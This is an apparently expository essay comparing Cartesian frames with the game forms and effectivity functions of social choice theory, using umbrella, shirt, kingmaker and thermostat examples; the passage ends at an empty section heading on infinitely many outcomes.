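# Cartesian frames compared with game forms and effectivity functions

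## What are a game form, an effectivity function and a Cartesian frame?

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of what an agent could do, laid out as a table. Each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a possible state of the agent's environment, and each cell holds the possible world that results from that row and column. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea in the essay *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual choices into a collective decision, have used nearly the same table, called a game form, since the 1970s. They also have a standard summary of what each group of players can bring about in a game form, called the effectivity function. The people who developed these objects were working on different problems, which explain much about the definitions.

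### Game forms: rules without preferences

The game form comes from a dispute about whether any voting system could rule out strategic voting, in which voters get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Theorists had long suspected that none could, and *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved this for all significant systems in which chance plays no part.

The paper's example is a points ballot. Three voters rank four candidates, w, x, y and z, who get four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. The first voter prefers them in the order x, y, z, w, and the other two in the order w, x, y, z. If everyone votes honestly, x wins with ten points against nine for w. If the third voter instead submits the ballot w, y, z, x, then x falls to eight points and w, that voter's real favourite, wins with nine.

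Someone who sincerely held the ranking w, y, z, x would have handed in the same ballot, and the counting rule treats the two voters alike. Whether a ballot is honest depends on the voter's preferences, but the rule includes only the ballots. Vlek (2009) concludes in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of seminar slides on the proof, that a set of rules alone does not determine which strategy is honest, so it makes no sense to ask whether anyone can manipulate the rules. The question makes sense only if we add, for each voter, a function from preferences to the strategy that expresses them honestly.

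Gibbard therefore proved a more general theorem about the rules alone, which he called a game form and described as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes" (a utility is a number for how much a player values an outcome). A game form consists of

- a list of players, 1 to n;
- a non-empty set of strategies for each player, Σ₁ to Σₙ;
- a set X of outcomes;
- an outcome function g: Σ₁ × … × Σₙ → X, which assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies.

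A game form becomes a game when each player is given a preference ranking over X. A strategy can be as simple as a mark on a ballot, or it can be a long contingency plan that covers every move the other players might make. Because a strategy can be a whole plan, a table can represent a process with many steps. A game is in normal form when it is written as a table of whole strategies, and in extensive form when it is written as a tree of moves that records what each player knows at each move. The cells of a normal-form table usually hold the players' payoffs, whereas the cells of a game form hold the outcomes.

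In *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, Peleg and Holzman (2017) give a three-player example that they credit to Hurwicz and Schmeidler. Players 2 and 3 each write down one of the outcomes a, b and c. Player 1, the kingmaker, names either player 2 or player 3, and the outcome is whatever the named player wrote. These rules are a complete game form, which doesn't include the players' preferences.

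A strategy is dominant for a player if it serves that player's preferences at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Using game forms, Gibbard could ask, without referring to honesty, which of them give every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. He showed that only trivial ones do. In Vlek's statement of the theorem, any game form with this property and at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who has, for each outcome, a strategy that produces it regardless of what everyone else does. The result on voting follows because a voting system proof against manipulation would make the honest ballot a dominant strategy for every voter.

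There is also a practical reason to keep rules and preferences apart. Abdou (2013), in *Interactive Governance. Power and Stability*, points out that a political designer can write down and publish every step of a procedure, but cannot know what its users will want and can require only that they obey the rules. The same procedure will also serve many committees with different members. The designer therefore needs to know how the procedure works under all the preferences its users might have.

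### Effectivity functions: who can force what

Gibbard's theorem, which Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, implies that nearly every voting rule invites strategic behaviour. The sensible next step is to find out how much each voter or group of voters can achieve under a given rule. *Decomposable Effectivity Functions* (Otten, Borm and colleagues, 1995) gives this as the reason for studying the distribution of power in a society, and names the effectivity function as a way to model that distribution.

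The concept comes from Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. They considered a committee whose members can coordinate their votes. For each coalition, meaning any group of players including a single one, and for each set B of outcomes, an effectivity function records whether the coalition can force the final outcome to lie in B. Forcing the outcome into B is the same as vetoing everything outside B, so one can also read the function as a record of blocking power. ("Can force" has two exact meanings, alpha- and beta-effectivity, which differ in whether the coalition must settle on its strategy before it knows what the others do.)

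In the kingmaker example, no single player can force anything, since even the kingmaker only decides whose choice will count. Any two players together can force any outcome. For example, the kingmaker can name player 2 after they agree that player 2 will write b, or players 2 and 3 can both write b. Peleg and Holzman's survey also describes a rule under which voters strike out alternatives in turn until one remains. With three voters and four alternatives, a single voter can keep any one alternative from winning, two voters can keep out any two, and all three together can bring about any alternative. Both rules take a lot of detail to write down in full, but their effectivity functions show the difference in power in a few lines.

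An effectivity function is also more informative than the older method of listing the winning coalitions, which are the groups that can force any alternative they choose. Under the veto rule, the only winning coalition is the whole committee, so the list would not show that each voter has a limited veto.

Peleg and Holzman place the effectivity function in a tradition that began with von Neumann and Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived from each game of strategy a second game that describes what coalitions can secure for themselves. They also note that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors independently developed essentially the same object in 1981, while working on rights. Gärdenfors treats a right as a group's ability to restrict society's choice to some subset of the possible states. A list of such rights therefore consists of pairs of a group and a set of states, as does an effectivity function.

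Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, took up this reading but worked in the reverse direction, starting from a constitution that assigns rights to people and groups, whereas Moulin and Peleg had started from the power of coalitions under a voting rule. Peleg derived an effectivity function from the constitution, then looked for game forms that let everybody exercise those rights at the same time. Several game forms may do this for one constitution.

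### Cartesian frames: options without a fixed agent

Garrabrant started from a problem with the usual mathematical picture of an agent, which he calls the cybernetic agent model. In this model, the agent repeatedly sends actions to the environment and receives observations back. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, has this design. To use the model, one must already know where the agent ends, what its inputs and outputs are, and in what order things happen. Real agents are parts of the world they act on, and for them none of this is obvious. For example, when a person speaks, the output could be either the movement of the mouth or the words.

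Garrabrant's response was to assume less. Begin with a set W of possible worlds, each of which may be a whole history. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where

- A is a set of possible ways the agent can be;
- E is a set of possible ways the environment can be;
- · is a function that takes an a from A and an e from E to a world a·e in W.

The definition includes nothing more, so it has no sensors, actuators or clock. Garrabrant avoids calling the elements of A "actions" because one element may stand for a momentary act and another for a policy that runs for a year. The elements of E cover everything else, including other agents, and one may also think of them as the agent's uncertainty about what would follow from its choices.

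Inputs and outputs then have to be derived from the pattern of the table. The theory replaces an output with any fact that the agent can make true or false by its choice of row. This resolves the puzzle about speech, because the movement of the mouth and the spoken words can both be such facts. The theory replaces an input with any fact on which the agent's choice can depend. Garrabrant compares the plan to Judea Pearl's work on causality, which recovers a diagram of causes from a large table of probabilities. He describes the whole project as applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like those of game theory, with a motivation like Hutter's.

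The word "frame" is used because the split into agent and environment is one of several ways to divide the same worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents the theory for philosophers, uses the example of a corporation. The agent is the whole corporation for some purposes, but for others it is the sales department, or one assistant in it, and the rest of the corporation becomes part of the environment. Much of the theory concerns how the table changes when the split between agent and environment changes.

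Decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best. In the same paper, Garrabrant and his co-authors instead study how the available acts change between a rough and a fine description of the world, and what several agents can do when they work as one. They describe a frame as a generalised decision matrix. It doesn't specify what the agent should do or what it will do.

### The same table under two descriptions

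Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk that October, begins with an agent who either takes an umbrella (u) or does not (n), while the weather is either rain (r) or sun (s). There are four possible worlds, and the frame is a 2×2 matrix:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

As a Cartesian frame, the matrix has A = {u, n}, E = {r, s} and W = {ur, us, nr, ns}, and the function · gives u·r = ur, u·s = us and so on. The agent picks a row, the environment supplies a column, and the cell is the resulting world. The agent can decide whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains, because each row contains one world with rain and one with sun. It also has to choose without knowing the weather, because no row stands for "umbrella only if it rains".

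As a game form, the matrix has two players, the agent and the weather. Their strategy sets are {u, n} and {r, s}, the outcomes are the four worlds, and the outcome function gives g(u, r) = ur, g(u, s) = us and so on. The weather can be a player even though it has no preferences, because a game form, unlike a game, doesn't specify players' preferences.

Social choice theory has had this matrix for decades, with people in both roles. Peleg describes a society of two members who each own a white shirt and a blue shirt and must wear one of them. Each has the right to choose his or her own. In the game form that Peleg gives for this society, the two choose simultaneously:

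| | white | blue |
|---|---|---|
| **white** | ww | wb |
| **blue** | bw | bb |

The first letter is the colour of the first person's shirt and the second letter is the colour of the second person's. Replacing "umbrella" and "rain" with "white", and "no umbrella" and "sun" with "blue", turns the umbrella matrix into this one. The first person can confine the outcome to {ww, wb} or to {bw, bb}, just as the agent can confine the world to {ur, us} or to {nr, ns}. Peleg calls the entries social states, meaning complete accounts of everything relevant to the members of the society, which is close to what Garrabrant means by a possible world at a coarse level of description.

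Unlike the weather, the second person has rights, may want to match the first person's colour or avoid it, and can make a deal. These differences matter to a social choice theorist, but the shirt table does not include them. Peleg observes that the table becomes the game of matching pennies or the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the preferences one adds.

Garrabrant noticed part of the resemblance, remarking that a frame looks much like a normal-form game with possible worlds in place of utilities. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast social choice theory with their framework, noting that Arrow's theorem concerns aggregating individual preferences into a group preference, while their framework works with actions. But game forms and effectivity functions are part of social choice theory, and they too describe what people can do before anyone's preferences are specified.

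How much of the theory of Cartesian frames did social choice theorists already have? Every frame may be a two-player game form, or some frames may fall outside the definition. If the facts an agent can make true are the sets for which a player is effective, forty years of theorems about effectivity may apply to frames. It is less clear whether effectivity theory has any counterpart to what an agent can observe, or to Garrabrant's hope of recovering the order of events from a table that does not record it. A game form's players are also fixed in advance, while a frame's agent can grow, shrink or split.

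## Is a Cartesian frame just a two-player game form?

In its bare data, a Cartesian frame (A, E, ·) over W is a two-player game form. The agent is player 1 and the environment is player 2, A and E are their strategy sets, W is the set of outcomes, and · is the outcome function. This meets Gibbard's definition of a game form, provided that A and E each have at least one element. Conversely, any two-player game form becomes a frame once we decide which player to call the agent. Neither theory limits the size of the table. Peleg allows infinitely many social states, and Garrabrant and colleagues allow infinite matrices.

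*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* identifies Cartesian frames with Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied as a generalisation of matrices and several other structures. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as models of agency, which leads to different mathematical questions. Cartesian frames likewise differ from game forms mostly in how people use the table.

### Agents and environments with no options

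Gibbard and Peleg both require every player to have at least one strategy. Garrabrant doesn't, so a frame may lack rows, columns, or both.

An agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row lies wholly inside S. An agent with no rows therefore can't ensure anything, not even W, the set of all worlds. This is stranger than ordinary powerlessness. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a powerless bystander has a frame with a single row, which contains all four umbrella worlds. The bystander can't change anything but can still ensure W, because that row lies inside it.

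Now suppose the frame has rows but no columns. The rows have no entries, so no entry falls outside S, whatever S is. By the definition, the agent can therefore ensure every set of worlds, including the empty set, which means it can ensure that it both has and does not have an umbrella.

The environment's powers follow by the same reasoning, with columns in place of rows. The agent and the environment together can force S if some cell contains a world in S, so they cannot force any S in an empty frame, which has no cells.

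| | Agent alone can force | Environment alone can force | Both together can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rows, some columns** | nothing | every set | nothing |
| **Some rows, no columns** | every set | nothing | nothing |
| **No rows, no columns** | nothing | nothing | nothing |

In an ordinary game form, a coalition never loses power by gaining a member, but in a Cartesian frame it can. If an agent can force every set of outcomes alone, then the agent and the environment acting together cannot force any.

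Empty frames also break two standard conditions on effectivity functions. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, calls them "liveness" (no coalition can force the empty set) and "safety" (every coalition can force the whole set of outcomes). All empty frames break safety, because the agent and the environment together can't force even W. When only one side is empty, the other side can force the empty set, which breaks liveness. Peleg imposes both conditions and treats them as obvious because some social state always comes about, but in a frame with no cells, no world comes about.

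Garrabrant allows agents with no options because he wants to combine frames. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second essay in his 2020 series, defines the sum of two frames, whose agent can choose which of the two to play. In the essay's example, Rebecca can play chess, or she can put her plate down on the board and have lunch. The rows of the sum are her chess options together with her lunch options. Each column pairs a chess environment with a lunch environment, because the environment must have a response to either decision.

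The frame with no rows and one column acts as zero for this operation. Adding it to another frame brings in no new rows, and pairing each old column with the one new column leaves the number of columns unchanged. Garrabrant needs an empty frame for much the same reason that zero is needed in arithmetic. The exceptions are useful inside his theory, but they don't describe any situation that a game form can't represent.

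### Worlds that do not appear in the table

Garrabrant and colleagues call the set of worlds that appear in the matrix the image of the frame. The image may be much smaller than W. For example, we could add a fifth world, m, to the four umbrella worlds, in which a meteor destroys the earth before the agent is born. The 2×2 umbrella matrix is a frame over these five worlds even though m does not appear in it.

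Gibbard's definition of a game form permits this too. Peleg adds the restriction when he moves from a game form to its effectivity function, where he assumes that the outcome function is onto, meaning that every outcome appears somewhere in the table. All the players together can then force any non-empty set of outcomes, a condition known as citizens' sovereignty or non-imposition. This is a natural requirement for a constitution, because if an outcome is missing from the table, the rules have excluded it before anyone acts.

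Definitions differ on whether every outcome must be reachable. *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014) gives a definition from Abdou and Keiding in which all the players together can also force every non-empty set of outcomes. *Beyond Ability* defines game forms, and what coalitions can enforce in them, without requiring that every outcome be reachable.

Deleting from W the worlds that don't appear in the matrix makes any frame meet Peleg's condition without changing what the agent can do. Every row lies inside the image, so a row lies inside S exactly when it lies inside the intersection of S with the image. The agent can therefore ensure S in the original frame if and only if it can ensure that intersection in the trimmed one.

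However, the trimming makes it harder to compare frames. Suppose the agent commits to taking the umbrella, so only the row u remains and the image is {ur, us}. If W still contains all four original worlds, the agent has ensured that it has an umbrella and has given up the power to go without one. But if we trim W to the two remaining worlds, having an umbrella becomes trivially true and the agent appears to have given up nothing. Garrabrant studies how frames relate to one another, so he has good reason to keep W fixed while the image shrinks.

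### Social states and possible worlds

Peleg's sets of social states are often small. In one example, the air in a shared office is either smoky or clear. In another, which he takes from Gibbard, Angelina stays single, marries Edwin or marries the judge.

The worlds of a frame can be detailed descriptions of the universe or just numbers. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions a model that describes the universe at the subatomic level and a frame whose "worlds" are pairs of utilities. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who must choose between the seaside road and the highway in rainy, cloudy or sunny weather. Each entry in the matrix for this example is a number for how much the driver likes the result.

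Both definitions require only a set, so none of this affects the mathematics of a single table. It matters more when the level of description changes, because frame theory has operations for moving between finer and coarser descriptions of the same worlds, whereas Peleg uses one set of social states throughout.

### The environment as the second player

A game form with three or more players can also become a frame if we choose a coalition as the agent and treat everyone else as part of the environment.

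The kingmaker decides which of two players' letters becomes the outcome. With the kingmaker as the agent, the frame has two rows, "name player 2" and "name player 3", and nine columns, one for each pair of letters the other two might write. Each row contains a, b and c, so the kingmaker alone can't exclude any outcome.

Every frame C = (A, E, ·) also has a dual frame, C* = (E, A, ⋆), in which e ⋆ a = a·e. The environment becomes the agent, the agent becomes the environment, and the matrix is transposed. The dual of the umbrella frame is:

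| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| **r** | ur | nr |
| **s** | us | ns |

In the dual, the weather determines the row and can ensure rain, {ur, nr}, or sun, {us, ns}. Taking the dual again restores the original frame.

If a frame represents a coalition in a game form, its dual represents all the other players. For example, the dual of the kingmaker's frame has nine rows and two columns, and its agent is the coalition of players 2 and 3. In the row where both players write b, both entries are b, so the coalition can force b.

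The swap is more puzzling for Garrabrant, because the columns may also represent what the agent doesn't know. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* points out that the dual then exchanges choice and uncertainty, so the "could" in "I could take an umbrella" trades places with the "could" in "it could rain". Garrabrant warns that "possible" may mean something different for the agent and for the environment, although the mathematics treats both kinds of possibility alike.

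He has a similar doubt about preferences. Adding a utility function for each side turns a frame into an ordinary normal-form game, but in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* he finds it "a bit weird" to give one to the environment. This isn't a problem in social choice theory, where the second player is usually a person. Coalitions are harder to interpret in frames for the same reason: formally, the agent and the weather can together bring about any of the four umbrella worlds, but they can't agree to do so.

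The symmetry is still useful, because any construction for agents can be turned into one for environments. We can take the duals of two frames, form their sum, and take the dual of the result. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* calls this the product of the frames. In Rebecca's case, the environment now decides whether she faces a chess game or lunch, and each of her rows must include a plan for both.

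### Duplicate rows and columns

Gibbard calls the rows strategies. Garrabrant calls them ways the agent can choose to be, and Garrabrant and colleagues, writing for philosophers, call them acts. The word makes little difference to the mathematics, since both traditions can treat two rows with the same entries as one.

Duplicates arise easily when a row is a complete plan. Suppose that an agent decides whether to go out and, if it goes out, whether to take an umbrella. Its plan must answer the second question even if it stays at home. Write hr and hs for the worlds in which the agent is at home in the rain and in the sun:

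| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **out, with umbrella** | ur | us |
| **out, without umbrella** | nr | ns |
| **home, would have taken umbrella** | hr | hs |
| **home, would not have taken umbrella** | hr | hs |

The last row repeats the one above it, because an agent that stays at home never acts on its plan for the umbrella. Game theorists merge such rows and call the resulting table the reduced normal form.

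Garrabrant and colleagues do the same for frames. Two rows a₀ and a₁ are equivalent if a₀·e = a₁·e for every e in E, and two columns e₀ and e₁ are equivalent if a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every a in A. Merging all equivalent rows and columns gives the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same apart from the labels on the rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues generally treat such frames as the same, on the grounds that the agent has the same choices in each.

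Merging duplicate rows and columns doesn't change what the agent can ensure. Each deleted row is identical to one that remains, and deleting a duplicate column doesn't remove any world from a row, because the remaining copy has the same entries. Merging also reduces the empty frames to three. If a frame has no columns, all its rows are identical and merge into one, and likewise for the columns of a frame with no rows. This leaves a frame with one row and no columns, a frame with one column and no rows, and a frame with neither. Apart from duplicates, the frames over W are the two-player game forms with outcomes in W plus these three empty frames.

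Game theorists often merge strategies that give every player the same payoffs. Equivalence by outcomes is stricter, because rows with identical worlds must have identical payoffs, but rows with different worlds can have identical payoffs too. If the agent in the example likes staying at home exactly as much as going out with an umbrella, whatever the weather, a reduction based on its payoffs would merge those rows, while the biextensional collapse would keep them separate.

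Game theorists have also used the stricter standard. *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) counts two strategies as equivalent if they lead to the same complete play whatever the other players do, and builds a reduced table from complete plays instead of payoffs. For a two-player game whose worlds are its complete plays, this reduction merges the same rows and columns as the biextensional collapse. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) uses the same kind of reduction to decide when two game trees are equivalent, which is relevant to whether one can recover a tree from its matrix.

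A real difference appears when the environment contains several people. Imagine three workers in Peleg's office, each of whom may smoke or refrain, with no rule against smoking. The air is smoky if anyone smokes. If the agent is the first worker, the environment has four columns: neither colleague smokes, only the second worker does, only the third does, or both do. The air is smoky in the last three columns whatever the agent does, so they merge:

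| | nobody else smokes | somebody else smokes |
|---|---|---|
| **smoke** | smoky | smoky |
| **refrain** | clear | smoky |

This frame would be the same whether the agent had one colleague or twenty. In the three-player game form, reduction merges duplicate strategies for each player separately. No player has any duplicates, because each worker's choice decides the state of the air when the other two refrain. The reduced game form therefore still has three players with two strategies each.

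## Is what an agent can ensure the same as effectivity?

Yes, an agent can ensure a set of worlds under exactly the same condition that lets a one-player coalition force a set of outcomes. Results that social choice theorists proved about committees therefore apply to frames, including a theorem about which combinations of powers an agent and its environment can have.

### One condition under two names

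In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can ensure S if every entry in some row is in S, and the environment can ensure S if every entry in some column is. Peleg calls a coalition alpha-effective for B if it has a joint strategy that keeps the outcome in B whatever the other players do. If the coalition is the agent alone, its joint strategies are the rows and the other players' choices are the columns, so the two conditions are the same.

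Garrabrant's terms "prevent" and "control" also translate into effectivity. An agent can prevent S if some row lies entirely in the complement W∖S. This is exactly when the agent is alpha-effective for W∖S. It can control S when it is alpha-effective for both S and W∖S.

The umbrella frame has four worlds and therefore 16 sets of worlds. The agent can ensure any set that includes at least one of the frame's two rows, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. There are seven such sets: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and W. The agent can prevent the complements of these seven. It can control only {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, because they are the only sets it can both ensure and prevent.

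Every alpha-effectivity function is closed under larger sets, a property Peleg calls monotonicity. Control lacks this property, since the agent can control {ur, us} but not the larger set {ur, us, nr}. Preventing the larger set would require a row containing only ns.

### Replying to the other side

Alpha-effectivity requires the coalition to have one strategy that puts the outcome in S whatever the others do. A coalition is beta-effective for S if, for each choice the others may make, it has a reply that puts the outcome in S. In a table, the agent is beta-effective for S if every column contains a world in S. Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, since a row entirely inside S gives every column an entry in S.

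The agent is beta-effective for S exactly when the environment cannot ensure W∖S. If the agent is not beta-effective for S, then some column has no entry in S. That column lies wholly inside W∖S, so the environment can ensure W∖S by choosing it. Conversely, if some column lies wholly inside W∖S, the agent has no reply to it that lands in S, so the agent is not beta-effective for S.

In the umbrella frame, S must contain at least one rainy world, ur or nr, and at least one sunny world, us or ns. There are three ways to choose the rainy worlds and three ways to choose the sunny ones, which gives nine sets. Seven of these are the sets the agent can ensure. The other two are {ur, ns}, in which the agent has an umbrella only if it rains, and {nr, us}, in which it has one only if the sun shines. In both cases the agent has a suitable reply to each kind of weather, but it must choose before it knows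 the weather.

### An agent that sees the weather

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also describes an agent that looks outside before deciding. Its options are now policies, so the matrix gains two rows:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **always take it** | ur | us |
| **never take it** | nr | ns |
| **take it only in rain** | ur | ns |
| **take it only in sun** | nr | us |

The agent can now also ensure {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, for a total of nine sets. When it could not see the weather, it was beta-effective for exactly these nine sets.

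If an agent sees the column before choosing, each of its options is a function f that assigns a row to every column. The option f ensures S if f(e)·e lies in S for every e. Such a function exists exactly when every column contains an entry in S, because f can pick a row for each column separately. So an agent could ensure S after seeing the column exactly when it is beta-effective for S without seeing the column.

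Peleg's two shirt-wearers produce the same matrix if they dress in turn. The first person chooses a shirt, and the second sees it before choosing. As before, the first letter in each cell is the first person's colour, but the rows now belong to the second person:

| | first wears white | first wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| **always white** | ww | bw |
| **always blue** | wb | bb |
| **match** | ww | bb |
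| **clash** | wb | bw |

Rain corresponds to the first person wearing a white shirt, and taking the umbrella corresponds to the second person wearing one. So ur becomes ww, us becomes bw, nr becomes wb, ns becomes bb, and "take it only in rain" becomes "match".

Peleg uses the example to show that a procedure can hand out more power than a constitution grants. When both dress at once, each can settle only his or her own shirt. When they dress in turn, the second person can also force the outcome into {ww, bb}. Nobody had a right to matching shirts, so Peleg concludes that the sequential procedure does not represent the constitution. An effectivity function thus registers an informational advantage as extra power. (Garrabrant has a separate definition of what an agent can observe.)

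Seeing the weather changes the agent's powers but not the environment's:

| | Agent cannot see the weather | Agent sees the weather |
|---|---|---|
| **Sets the agent can ensure** | 7 | 9 |
| **Sets for which the agent is beta-effective** | 9 | 9 |
| **Sets the agent can control** | 2 | 4 |
| **Sets the environment can ensure** | 7 | 7 |

The last row stays the same because the new policies only rearrange entries that each column already had. The r column still contains ur and nr, and the s column still contains us and ns.

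### Tight game forms

When the agent cannot see the weather, neither the agent nor the environment can settle some questions alone. The agent can't ensure {ur, ns}, since neither row lies inside that set, and the environment can't ensure the complement, {nr, us}, since neither column lies inside it.

A two-player game form is tight if this never happens, meaning that for every S, either one player can force S or the other can force its complement. The first umbrella matrix is therefore not tight, but the second is. If S contains a rainy world and a sunny world, one of the four rows consists of just those two worlds, so the agent can ensure S. If S has no rainy worlds or no sunny worlds, a whole column lies in W∖S, so the environment can ensure W∖S. By the same reasoning, a frame is tight if its agent has at least one option and sees the whole state of the environment before acting.

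The property has several names. Abdou (1995) calls a finite game form tight when its alpha- and beta-effectivity functions are equal. This is the same property because, as calculated above, the two functions differ only on sets that neither side can settle. Peleg calls an effectivity function with this property maximal. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly 2001) uses the same term and compares the property to determinacy in a game that one of two players must win. In a determined game, if player 1 cannot force a win, player 2 can. Pauly's example of a game without the property has two rows, two columns and four different outcomes, so it is the first umbrella matrix with other labels.

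No frame of that kind can be tight. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2022) notes that a tight game form can have all its entries different only if one of the players has a single strategy. Suppose a table has at least two rows and two columns and no repeated entries, and let S contain one world from each column, not all from the same row. No row lies inside S, so the row player cannot ensure S, and no column lies outside S, so the column player cannot prevent it. A tight frame with at least two rows and two columns must therefore repeat some world, as the second umbrella matrix does. A fine enough description of the world distinguishes every combination of option and environment. At that level of detail, if the agent has at least two options and the environment has at least two possible states, there is always some set of worlds that the agent cannot ensure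 and the environment cannot prevent.

In a 2×2 table, a set escapes both players only if it contains both worlds on one diagonal and neither world on the other. Such a set exists whenever the two diagonals have no world in common, and this can happen in three ways:

- Each diagonal repeats one world. Two people each show a coin, and the outcome records only whether the coins match.
- One diagonal repeats a world and the other does not. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, use the familiar case of two people who each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They may end up together at Bach, together at Stravinsky, or apart, and the table doesn't distinguish the two ways of being apart.
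- All four worlds differ, as in the first umbrella matrix.

*More on discrete convexity* (2023) uses a theorem of Shapley's to show that these are the only minimal cases. Any finite two-player game form that is not tight can therefore be reduced to one of the three by deleting rows and columns. The converse fails, because the second umbrella matrix is tight although its first two rows are the first umbrella matrix.

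### Two forced sets always meet

Any set that the agent can ensure shares at least one world with any set that the environment can ensure. If the agent can ensure S and the environment can ensure T, then some row a lies inside S and some column e lies inside T. The entry a·e is in both the row and the column, so it lies in both S and T.

In particular, if one side can ensure S, the other cannot ensure W∖S, a property Pauly calls regularity. So if the agent can control S, the environment can ensure neither S nor W∖S.

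The fact explains a result in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that looks odd at first. Add a third column to the umbrella matrix for the meteor, so that both rows now end in the world m:

| | r | s | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |

Garrabrant observes that this agent controls nothing, although when it exists it still decides about the umbrella. The environment can ensure {m}, so every set the agent can ensure contains m. But m can't be in both S and W∖S, so the agent can't ensure both.

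The same argument works for any two coalitions with no member in common. If one can force S and the other can force T, they can each play the strategy that does so, and the outcome then lies in S ∩ T. An effectivity function with this property is called superadditive. (The word "additive" alone would be wrong, because a union of coalitions can often do more than the separate powers of its parts would imply.)

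### Which powers can a table produce?

Every game form has an effectivity function that is monotone and superadditive. Conversely, by the representation theorem, any effectivity function that has these two properties and meets Peleg's usual conditions (liveness, safety and citizens' sovereignty) comes from some game form. Moulin proved the theorem in 1983 for finitely many outcomes, and Peleg's 1998 proof also covers infinite sets.

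For frames, the theorem applies to two lists of subsets of W, one of sets the agent should be able to ensure and one of sets the environment should be able to ensure. Each list must contain W and every superset of a set already on it, and neither may contain the empty set. Superadditivity then requires only that each set on the agent's list share a world with each set on the environment's list. They must overlap because each row of a frame's table shares an entry with each column. If the lists meet these conditions, some frame over W has exactly those powers.

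Suppose two housemates share a thermostat that can make the house cold (c), mild (m) or hot (h). The first may rule out hot, the second may rule out cold, and neither should have any other power. The first should therefore be able to ensure {c, m} and W, and the second {m, h} and W. Since {c, m} and {m, h} have m in common, by the theorem such a table exists, although the obvious one does not work.

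Giving each housemate just two strategies, "veto" and "don't veto", doesn't work. If both use their vetoes, the result must be m. If only the first does, the result must be c, since another m would fill that row with m and let the first housemate force a mild house. For the same reason, if only the second uses the veto, the result must be h. The remaining cell is in the row where the first housemate doesn't veto. That row already contains h, and it also needs both c and m, or the first housemate could rule out another outcome by choosing it, but the remaining cell can hold only one of them.

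The remedy is to replace "don't veto" with three strategies, the numbers 1, 2 and 3:

| | veto cold | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **veto hot** | m | c | c | c |
| **1** | h | c | m | h |
| **2** | h | m | h | c |
| **3** | h | h | c | m |

If both housemates name numbers, their sum determines the temperature: sums of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 give c, m, h, c and m respectively. Every numbered row and every numbered column contains all three temperatures, so naming a number rules nothing out. The top row contains only c and m, and the left column only m and h, so each housemate has the intended veto and no other power.

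### General constructions and their size

Peleg's proof uses a similar device for any number of players. Each player announces three things:

- a coalition that includes the player, together with a set that this coalition can force;
- a number from 1 to n, where n is the number of players;
- a rule that picks one outcome from any non-empty set of outcomes.

A coalition's announcement counts only if all its members name that coalition and the same set. The outcome must lie in every set announced in this way, and superadditivity guarantees that these sets have an outcome in common. The sum of the numbers determines which player's rule is used to select the final outcome.

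A coalition can force any set it is entitled to if all its members name that set, but it can't force any other set. Suppose it tries to force a set C that it isn't entitled to. The players outside the coalition can announce no restriction, and one of them can adjust a number to get the final pick. Monotonicity guarantees that some outcome outside C is still available, and that player picks it.

This always works, but it can produce far more strategies than necessary. In the thermostat example, each housemate belongs to two coalitions. A housemate can name two sets alone and seven as part of the pair, which makes nine possible announcements. Each strategy combines an announcement with one of two numbers and one of 24 rules for picking from sets of temperatures, so each housemate has 9 × 2 × 24 = 432 strategies, compared with four in the table above. Adding a fourth temperature would raise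 the number of picking rules from 24 to 20,736.

In *On effectivity functions of game forms*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2010) found a construction that can need far fewer strategies. They point out that the number of strategies in both Moulin's and Peleg's constructions may be doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function, whereas in theirs it grows in proportion to that size.

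Boros and colleagues also consider a designer who only needs to guarantee certain powers and doesn't mind if the procedure gives people more. They prove that a game form can provide every power on a list exactly when the list is "weakly superadditive". With two players, this means that each set guaranteed to one player must share an outcome with each set guaranteed to the other, as in the shared-entry argument. If so, adding every superset of the listed sets to both lists meets the conditions of the representation theorem.

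With more players, checking them two at a time isn't enough. Suppose the outcomes are x, y and z, and a designer wants player 1 to be able to force {x, y}, player 2 {y, z} and player 3 {x, z}. Any two of these sets share an outcome, but no outcome is in all three, so no game form can give the players all three powers. This makes the relaxed condition harder to check. The technical report that preceded the article, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009), shows that testing ordinary superadditivity takes polynomial time, whereas testing the weak version is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

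### A correction for infinitely many outcomes

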